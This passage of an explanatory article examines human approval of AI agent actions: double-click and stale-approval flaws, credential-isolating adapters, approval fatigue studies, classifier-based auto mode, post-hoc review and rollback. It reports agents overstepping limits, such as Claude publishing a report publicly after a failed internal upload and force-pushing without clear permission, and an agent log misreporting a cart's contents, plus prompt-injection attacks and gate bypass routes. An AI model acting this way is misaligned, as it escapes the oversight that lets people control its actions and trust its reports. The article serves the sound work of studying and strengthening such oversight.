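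Extra answers can go through for about as long as the approved step takes to run. When that step took two seconds, four answers spread over as much as one second all went through. A refund that waits on a slow payment company therefore gives an impatient person plenty of time to click again.

Another problem can occur when a clerk changes their mind. LangGraph lets a program return to a saved pause and try a different answer, but when Khan did this, LangGraph reused the first answer. In a test with a live model, the tool ran a second time with the old value. In the shop, a clerk who approved $80 and then went back to change it to $40 could send $80 twice.

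The remedy for double clicks is to mark the approval as used in the shared database, in a single operation that can succeed for only one process. Khan built this as an optional add-on for LangGraph. In tests with two competing processes, one carried out the step and the other got an error before doing anything, in all ten repetitions.

The payment system can also help if it accepts an idempotency key, a label that marks repeated requests as the same one, because it then makes at most one payment for each key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded time. Because the time is rounded, two clicks on either side of a rounding boundary get different keys and cause two payments. Using the approval's number as the key would avoid this.

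### Approvals that no longer fit the action

Suppose the agent proposes the $80 refund on Friday. The customer gets tired of waiting, disputes the charge with her card company, and has her money back by Sunday. On Monday the clerk approves the request, which still shows Friday's order record, and the customer receives another $80. LangChain advises developers to recheck prices, stock and policies after a long pause, before making any change.

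An answer can also reach the wrong request. If an Airflow task replaces its request while the clerk is reading it, the web page rejects the clerk's answer. A program that answers through Airflow's API gets this protection only if it sends the request's creation time. Otherwise Airflow applies the answer to whatever request is now waiting, so an approval meant for an email might approve a refund.

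*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security flaws, all since fixed, from three agent products. In five, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. The shop would have this second problem if the clerk's screen showed the amount of a refund but not the card it was going to. Such flaws do occur in widely used products, but this collection doesn't measure how often approvals go wrong.

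Checking the approval again just before acting catches only some of these cases. Santos-Grueiro ran a workflow in which one service held the approvals and another held the records to change. A second check stopped every action whose approval the owner had already withdrawn, but let through every action whose approval the owner withdrew between the check and the change.

In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a permit that covers one exact action, works once and expires soon. The service that makes the change uses up the permit in the same indivisible step as the change. This also stopped the late withdrawals in all 15 attempts. One remaining weakness is that an issued permit stays usable until it expires, even if the owner changes their mind.

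### Guarded Commits

All of these precautions fail if the agent can get around the gate. Before there were agents, the person who approved a change to a company's code usually held the password or token needed to make it. Now the agent's process may hold that credential while a person reviews the change somewhere else. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out that coding agents typically run commands in a terminal with access to the user's credentials. In the shop, an agent that can run commands and read the payment password can issue refunds without using the refund tool.

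Their design gives the credential to a separate program, the adapter, and keeps it away from the agent. When someone approves an action, the system records the decision, a copy of the evidence the person saw, and a hash of the approved item, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the item does. The adapter carries out an irreversible action only if four conditions hold:

- The run actually passed through the kind of approval that its plan requires for this action.
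- The decision was made under the version of the policy, and of the approval records, that the system fixed at the start.
- The item the adapter is about to use has the same hash as the one the person approved. If the person edited it, the hash is that of the edited version.
- If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, that reuse or rule meets its own conditions.

In the kettle example, the adapter would block a refund of $800 if the clerk had approved $80. It would probably not detect that the card company had already returned the money, because none of the conditions requires it to look up the order again after approval. Santos-Grueiro's permits can cover such changes if the policy lists the card dispute as something to check.

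The evidence that the design works is limited. Bindschaedler and colleagues generated 999 artificial plans, some sound and some with a missing, wrong or incomplete approval step. Their checker accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This shows that the checking algorithm works on the kinds of fault they inserted. They didn't test whether an agent could bypass the adapter, and they didn't run the design in a live system.

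They also converted 271,035 records of past human decisions on code changes, translations and writing suggestions into the format of their design. In all 252,386 records that included the item under review, the system reproduced its hash exactly. This is a useful check on record keeping, but it provides little evidence about whether the design prevents bad actions.

In the same records, when the system reused past decisions only for matching cases, it skipped 0.9% of code reviews and rarely differed from the human decision. For writing suggestions, it skipped 72% of reviews, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the person had done. An automatic rule for short, low-risk translations did worse, differing from the human decision in roughly 63% of the extra cases it let through. A difference isn't always a mistake, since an editor may change a sentence for style, but a system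 that reuses an earlier approval may be allowing something the person would now decide differently.

### What a pause guarantees

A pause can guarantee that no gated effect happens without an answer, but only if nothing can bypass the gate and silence never counts as approval. The harness must also tie each answer to an exact action and use it only once, so that one approval allows only one refund.

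The basic waiting mechanism seems reliable. In each of the three toolkits where the test was possible, Khan killed the process while a run was waiting for a person. Every time, the question was still pending after the crash, and the approved step ran once after the person answered.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that a run will finish. One of those three toolkits, pydantic-graph, failed to load its own saved file after Khan crashed it in the middle of a step instead of during the wait. The run duplicated nothing because it couldn't continue. A shop with this problem would never send an unapproved refund, but it would also fail to send some approved ones.

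The answer also may not come from a person. In the sample code in LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop*, a dangerous tool waits for a reply from a user named Laurie. The program that collects the reply fills in her name automatically, and LlamaIndex notes that another agent could supply the answer. A company that needs a human decision therefore has to check who is answering. Airflow, for example, can allow only named users to answer a request.

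The pause also doesn't ensure a good decision. A clerk who approves forty refunds without reading them still meets its requirement, and this is more likely with approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with many harmless requests. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their design, which can prove that someone approved an action under the policy but not that the decision was correct.

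A blocking pause gives no protection against actions that don't trigger it. If the shop holds refunds for approval but lets the agent send emails without approval, the agent can still promise a customer $400 in writing.

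## How well people catch errors at pause points

When an action does trigger a pause, the protection depends on the person who answers. The case for blocking as a way to prevent mistakes has four premises:

1. The person sees the action before it happens.
2. The person pays attention to it.
3. The person understands what it will do.
4. The person can refuse it, and does so if it is wrong.

The clerk stops a bad refund if all four premises hold; otherwise, the pause only delays it. If each premise held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the clerk would stop only about 41% of bad refunds. Most of the evidence on these premises comes from programmers, because coding agents ask for permission often.

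### Prompts that nobody sees

People can't catch errors at permission prompts they have switched off, and many people switch them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, start in a mode that skips permission prompts. It also reports that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions through which an agent can do almost anything on a computer.

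*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without a prompt, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the user got a prompt, but it didn't show what the command would do. A few reports fall into both groups. Because the analysis covers only cases where something went wrong, it doesn't show how often skipping prompts causes harm.

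### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August, the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic takes such rates as a sign of approval fatigue.

The rate alone can't show that. Suppose the shop's clerk gets 1,000 refund requests, ten of them bad. A clerk who reads every request and refuses only the bad ones approves 99%, just one point less than a clerk who approves everything unread. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less attentive, that Claude proposed fewer bad commands, or that the two posts counted differently.

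The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so a general reluctance to refuse doesn't explain the 97%. But these rejections don't show that users are good at finding dangerous plans. A programmer can reject a plan just because she would prefer a different design, and the crowd workers in the earlier study of plan editing mostly trusted the faulty plans.

Surveys give more direct evidence about attention, though it is self-reported. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61%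 still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap that could easily be chance.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They needed to adjust for this because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. Training developers on the dangers may therefore do little to reduce careless approvals.

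### Dangerous commands planted in a test

To measure how well people catch errors at pause points, Anthropic ran a coding study through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

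The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic then compared them with auto mode, a feature in which a classifier, a language model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, answers in the person's place. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

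| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier stopped by itself.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The fall is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter shifts for the clerk would at best return the refusal rate to 17%. It's also unclear how much of the fall is due to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether the planted command came at a random point, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

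The 13.6% rate may not hold for real users, because the testers had little to lose if a command wiped a folder in a test environment. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since the post announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. The post doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how clearly dangerous they were. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The March post partly addresses this by reporting that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

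People did much better in an experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached, meaning the agent went further than it should have. Those who approved actions one at a time refused 142 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or about 60%. That is more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers, though it would still be a poor record for a shop's refunds.

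The difference may come from how rare the bad actions were. When seven of 18 prompts are bad, participants soon learn that some should be refused, and they have little time to get bored. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad command, in some cases after 50 harmless ones. Ordinary work is probably closer to Anthropic's test, although people at work have more reason to protect their files.

### Why repeated prompts lose their effect

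People respond less to a signal as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. In *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, Ebert and colleagues (2023) review an experiment that scanned the brains of people viewing security warnings. The brain response was already weaker at the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. It also fell more for security warnings than for general software.

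Habituation can spread from one system to another. A clerk who clicks through forty refund prompts may also click through a rare request to delete an account, especially if it comes in the same box with the same buttons. People stay more attentive to warnings whose appearance changes each time. Ebert and colleagues describe this as a remedy for habituation to security warnings, and it could presumably help with agents too, though it would make the screen more irritating.

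The behavioural evidence on habituation to warnings is less clear. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) includes a 2019 replication that failed to reproduce the original study's data. However, the replication added a payment for participants and used a different statistical test. The original finding may have been weak, or the payment may have kept people alert.

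People do heed some warnings. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) reports an experiment in which 79% of participants turned back at a warning that blocked the page, against 13% when the warning appeared alongside the content. In a study that Ebert and colleagues cite, however, 53% of participants clicked past warnings on a banking site and typed in their passwords. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of browser security warnings without reading them, but the study they cite is about how security-centre analysts regard alarms.

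Stopping people can clearly work, but a browser blocks a page only occasionally, when it has detected something suspicious. An agent's harness may stop a programmer for every routine command, and if almost all of those stops are false alarms, she has little reason to read the next one.

### Reading a command without knowing its effect

Even an attentive person may not understand what they are being asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks like an ordinary installation step, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, including a line that deletes files. To catch that line, the person would have to read the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

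Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to let an agent act. The practitioners understood agents mainly through things they could inspect, such as changed files and logs. They were less sure what happened to their data or what else the agent did out of sight. They decided partly by asking whether an action fitted the task. This is a sensible test, but a harmful action that looks relevant will pass it.

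Having something concrete to inspect may help people catch errors. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show changes to a file line by line, less often approved four sensitive kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review. This may be because careful people both inspect diffs and review sensitive actions closely. Still, a prompt that lists the files a command will delete seems easier to judge than one that prints the command.

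Reviewing an agent's work at a pause only works if what the person reads is true. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one task, the agent helped to choose a job candidate, and a hidden note in a CV distorted its advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% identified the attack. In some scenarios, experts were more easily deceived than other participants. The study covered work with an agent in general, not permission prompts, but a clerk who approves refunds from the agent's own summary of each complaint also relies on what the agent reports.

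People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood. Three quarters of those participants felt confident that they could recognise risks from AI, and in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checking an agent's code were often highly confident while missing hidden defects. Li and colleagues found that extra security warnings can backfire, often increasing people's trust in the agent, apparently because people took the warnings as a sign of openness. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and make checking easy.

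### What happens after a refusal

The fourth premise has the most support. The toolkits hold an action until someone answers, and people reject plans and turn back from dangerous web pages. But a refusal stops only one tool call, and the agent may try another way.

Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Nobody had refused the upload, but a refusal would have left Claude with the same unfinished task. A person who refuses one action may therefore have to recognise a worse one a minute later. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the only options are yes and no, a programmer who doesn't want the report shared outside the company can only refuse each upload as it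 comes up.

### Four ways of interrupting a person

An approval request also interrupts whatever else the person is doing, which can lead to errors in that other work. *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* (McFarlane and Latorella, 2002) describes an experiment in which airline pilots flew a simulator resembling a Boeing 747. Procedures that air traffic control interrupted were about 53% more likely to contain errors.

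The damage depends partly on who chooses the moment. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, compared four methods:

- Immediate: the new task appears at once, whatever the person is doing.
- Negotiated: the computer announces the task, and the person decides when to take it up.
- Mediated: a program holds the task back until the person seems less busy.
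- Scheduled: tasks wait for fixed times.

Thirty-six volunteers, most of them engineering students, played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. Each diplomat had to bounce three times to reach safety. The interruption was a small puzzle in which they picked which of two coloured shapes matched a third, sometimes by colour and sometimes by shape. The game kept running while the puzzle covered it.

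Under the immediate method, each puzzle appeared as soon as it was due. Under the negotiated method, a brief flash announced each puzzle, and the player could switch between the game and the puzzles at any time. Under the mediated method, the system counted the diplomats in the air and generally waited for a quiet moment. Under the scheduled method, it switched to the puzzles every 25 seconds. Every participant practiced for about an hour and then tried every method. Each trial lasted four and a half minutes and included 59 diplomats and 80 puzzles.

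| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Fewest wrong puzzle answers | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Puzzles completed | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Promptness on puzzles | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Participants' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

McFarlane found no significant difference between methods that share a cell. The result on wrong answers needs some care, because people also attempted more puzzles under the immediate method than under the negotiated and scheduled ones. When wrong answers are measured as a share of puzzles attempted, the only significant difference is between the immediate and scheduled methods.

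If the game stands for the clerk's other work and the puzzles for approval requests, the negotiated method protects the other work, but some requests wait a long time or get no answer. That is tolerable when the refund stays on hold until the clerk answers, but it would be dangerous with a veto window, where an unanswered request goes through. The comparison is loose because matching two shapes takes a moment and no background knowledge, whereas a refund may require reading a whole correspondence. McFarlane also calls the design advice tentative. Of the 36 participants, 17 liked the negotiated method best, and the rest split fairly evenly among the other three.

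### Letting a classifier answer

Auto mode resembles the mediated method, except that the program in the middle usually answers the request itself. Plainly safe actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. The harness sends riskier ones to the classifier, which makes a quick decision and then takes a slower look at anything it flagged. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

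Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't replace the person in this way, and two of their reasons apply however capable the model is. First, only the user can say what they intended. If the manager agreed with a customer by phone to refund half the price of an $80 kettle, a full refund would still look proper to any classifier. Second, an attacker who can mislead the agent with planted text may be able to mislead the judging model too.

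They accept that frequent approvals exhaust people, but they would improve the prompts rather than remove the person. Early browser warnings also failed, they point out, until designers simplified the language and showed fewer of them. They are also reassured that none of the production systems they examined in April 2026 relied on a model to judge intent. This argument was never strong, and auto mode has weakened it by using a classifier to check whether the user authorised each action.

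Anthropic's design partly protects the classifier from attacks. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read, so text planted on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, the classifier still missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it.

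In a second outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through planted text succeeded in auto mode. This result shows little about the classifier, because even with no permission checks, such attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only about once in a thousand attempts. The study by Li and colleagues suggests that people are not a reliable defence against deception.

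Anthropic's own results support Wang and colleagues on intent. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change. Claude took this to include a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier allowed it, although a quick question to the user would have settled what they meant.

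The two arguments therefore concern different errors. Anthropic's experiment is about commands that are dangerous for almost anybody, and a classifier, which doesn't get tired, looks much better at catching those than a hurried person. Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned with actions that are wrong for a particular user. The planted commands can't test how well people catch those actions, because the testers had no projects or private plans of their own at stake.

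Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may well have chosen manual approval for riskier work. One engineer Vorwerck interviewed switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure, and checks each tool call by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious accidents even if people reviewed as well as the classifier.

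Wang and colleagues favour letting software settle the routine cases and asking the person about the rest. Fewer prompts should mean less fatigue, but that may not be enough to make people catch errors. In Yan's experiment, the 44 participants who had an automated reviewer were still prompted about all seven overreaching actions each, or 308 in total. They approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. The simulated day was too short to cause much fatigue, so the experiment can't show how much fatigue a filter would prevent over a week.

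Software also can't safely learn what a person wants from their past clicks. Wang and colleagues cite a system that predicts users' permission decisions with 85% accuracy. For Claude Code, a program that always predicted "approve" would be right 97% of the time but would never block an action. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the user may have approved only out of tiredness.

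Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode beats careful review. In its March post, it wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. In the August post, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. On 22 October, the company said in an update that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. Many users of those apps who are affected won't be programmers, and the figures in the post come only from Claude Code.

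## Review after the agent has produced something

When a classifier answers an agent's permission requests, a person may not look at the work until the agent has finished. By then, some outputs may still be waiting for release, while others have already taken effect.

### Held outputs and finished effects

Review before release delays the output without pausing the run. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes an example built in n8n, a program for connecting online services. Every 15 minutes, the workflow collects and sorts new Gmail messages, has a language model write replies, and saves them as drafts. The workflow never pauses for review, but no customer receives a reply until a person presses "send". This review can prevent a bad email just as effectively as a blocking pause can, and the customer waits just as long.

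In software, this review usually happens through a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. If the company releases merged code a week later, it has a second chance to remove a mistake before it reaches customers, but if it releases the code automatically within minutes, it has very little time to do so.

Review before release covers only actions that are still on hold. Suppose the shop's agent has refunded $80 and drafted an email to tell the customer. While reading the draft, the clerk realises that the customer bought the kettle from another shop. She can delete the email, but the $80 has already been sent. A company's promise of "human review of every output" may therefore not cover what its agent does before producing the output.

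Explicit approval before an outside action seems to be rare, at least in published designs. Tang and colleagues found a human approval step between the model and an outside action in 2.78% of 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models. In 26.5%, the model's output led straight to an outside action, and in another 41.8% it passed only through software checks or branching. These are shared templates, which may differ from what companies run. The count also included only explicit approval steps, so it probably missed workflows that save a draft for someone to send.

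### GoEX and the case for judging results

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people should often judge an agent's results instead of its proposals. They call this "post-facto validation". Code is hard to read, so a person may find it easier to see what a command did than to predict what it will do. A clerk who can't read a database command would still notice that half the orders had disappeared. Patil and colleagues compare judging results to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but they accept that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

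Letting the agent act first is tolerable only if someone can repair or limit the damage. GoEX, software for running an agent's actions, therefore pairs actions with ways to undo them. For calls to outside services, the developer can supply the pairs, or a language model can write the reversing call. GoEX records whether a reversal worked, for use in later runs. Its stated philosophy is that "we allow the LLM to be wrong at most once", but even one mistake can be serious if it is a large payment.

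For databases and files, GoEX offers a choice between running a reversal written by the model and restoring a saved version. It can test a reversal by running the action and then the reversal in an isolated environment, and comparing the result with the starting point. Copying a whole database for this test would take a lot of computing resources, so the model writes a small imitation of it. A reversal that works on the imitation might still fail on the real database.

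Saved versions are more reliable. GoEX tracks files with Git, a program that stores successive versions. For a database, it makes the change inside a transaction, which the database can still cancel, and keeps the transaction open until the user decides. The database method is review before release, because the change isn't final until the user accepts it. Meanwhile, other users may have to wait for the transaction to close.

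Patil and colleagues suggest that more services should offer dry runs, which preview an action's result without carrying it out. People can then judge the result before it takes effect, so even if results are easier to judge than code, that doesn't justify carrying out every action before review. Patil and colleagues don't test whether people make better decisions this way.

### Undoing, compensating and containing

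Research on automated planning has a strict definition of reversibility. As *POLAR* (2026) explains it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that existed before it. Many corrections in ordinary business fall short of that:

| Method | In the shop | What it may leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a saved version | Bring back a deleted order record | The loss of changes made since the save |
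| Compensate with an opposite action | Recover a mistaken $80 refund | An annoyed customer, or one who won't pay |
| Contain the damage in advance | Cap total refunds at $500 a day | Up to $500 of bad refunds a day |
| None of these | Apologise for an email that revealed a customer's address | The disclosure itself |

Restoring a saved version works only for things the shop controls. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own state, such as its context and accumulated information, from the state of the world. If the shop returns its agent to a checkpoint from before the refund, the customer still has the money, but the agent has no record of paying it and might pay again.

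Containment, like any other limit on scope, has to be in place before the run, and it limits how much damage the agent can do before someone reviews its work. A sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, keeps changes away from the real files until someone transfers them. GoEX uses a cruder limit, searching the user's request for the name of a service and making only that service's credentials available. A request to send a Slack message therefore doesn't give the agent access to the user's bank account, though the agent can still send an embarrassing message on Slack.

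Compensation comes from database research of the 1980s. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the standard method, the saga, which splits a long transaction into small ones and gives each an operation that can undo its side effects. Suppose the agent refunds the customer, closes the order and reserves a free kettle as an apology. To compensate, the harness would release the kettle, reopen the order and recover the $80. The harness works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

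Several later systems apply this to agents. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds a workflow, and STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions that an "Undo Agent" can reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find each compensating action and its inputs. A model that refunded the wrong order might also try to recover the money from the wrong customer. Atomix holds irreversible effects behind a gate, according to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026).

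*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that records how reversible each operation is but doesn't automatically reverse outside effects. Any compensating action needs its own authorisation. That seems right for the shop, since customers are likely to object more to an unexpected $80 charge than to an unexpected $80 refund.

Before compensating, the shop also has to know what happened. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* points out that an error message from a remote service doesn't prove that the action failed. If the connection to the payment company drops, the refund may or may not have gone through. A program that assumes it did and takes the money back could charge a customer who never received a refund.

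These systems mainly help when software can detect that something has gone wrong. A refund to the wrong customer produces no error, so compensation starts only when a person notices. A rollback system is little use if nobody knows it should run, which weakens WorkOS's suggestion that companies may be able to skip human involvement where a trusted rollback system exists.

A late review can also leave fewer ways to undo a mistake. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classes actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last class. An action's class can depend on when the reviewer looks. Some email programs allow a few seconds to recall a message, so someone who reads the log the next morning is too late. Other agents may also have acted on the mistake by then, and the paper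 notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others.

Rollback is still uncommon in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the shop discovered that a photograph of a cracked kettle was fake, the clerk could then list all forty refunds that relied on it instead of searching for them one by one, though recovering the money would still be difficult.

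### How well people check finished work

People have to find an agent's mistake before they can correct it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that uses a web browser and shows a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

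In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and read the trace. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors and left out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. The person and agent together got the following wrong:

- adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online order, in one of nine attempts
- listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, in five of ten attempts
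- calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, in ten of twelve attempts

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the request. The agent's log listed all three items as being in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. Because people could also step in during the runs, these failures don't reflect review afterwards alone.

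The second study covered only finished tasks, and eight of its participants had also taken part in the first. It compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of the steps, a written answer with links to evidence, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the specification. The specification also took the longest to review. Each format was tested on different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap.

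For the third study, the researchers built the specification into a new interface. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if the agent couldn't confirm it, or a red cross if the agent's findings contradicted it. Each item linked to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the existing one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

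The table gives each difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with an adjustment for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Existing interface | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
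| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The often-quoted gain in speed, −0.65, applies only to wrong answers that participants correctly rejected. Its interval includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The rise in confidence is only slightly better supported.

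Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new interface, but there were 48 judgements with each interface, so the rise amounts to only two more correct judgements. The averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The improvement came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the existing interface. The new interface also made people more confident about the 11 wrong answers they missed.

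Some features of the study may have hidden a benefit. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the interfaces. On the other hand, the researchers prepared the specifications by hand, and software that produced them automatically would presumably make mistakes.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". A sensible process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because good and bad runs can follow the same outline. Suppose the agent visits the aquarium's website, finds the prices, works out the cost of daily tickets for four visits and subtracts the cost of the passes. This method is right, but it can still give the wrong saving if the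 agent guessed one of the prices. If the summary leaves out the guess, the reader can't distinguish this run from a correct one.

More detail would include the guess but make it harder to find. Participants in the first study already found the full trace long and repetitive. People also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The shop's clerk could confirm that the kettle costs $80 without learning whether the photograph is genuine.

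The trace also mostly shows what the agent did, so it is less likely to reveal a better source the agent never opened or a choice it made without comment. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and Washington state residents had a separate rate. The agent usually assumed the family lived outside the state, and only two participants noticed. Listing the agent's assumptions should help, and participants liked the lists. But a list of assumptions is also reassuring, and one participant accepted answers partly because the assumptions made sense.

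The new interface showed a green tick even when the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement. The researchers think these ticks may have contributed to the rise in confidence.

These results partly support Patil and colleagues. The outcome-focused specification did better than the process-focused flowchart. But while anyone who looks in the cart can see that a pizza order is missing an item, a person can't judge an answer such as "you will save $212" by looking at it, because nobody knows the number in advance.

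### More changes than reviewers can read

Agents also increase the amount of work people have to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

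The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI may not have caused all of this increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate of AI's effect was a factor of 1.46. Whatever the cause, each reviewer had about twice as much to review, because the company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times.

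| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

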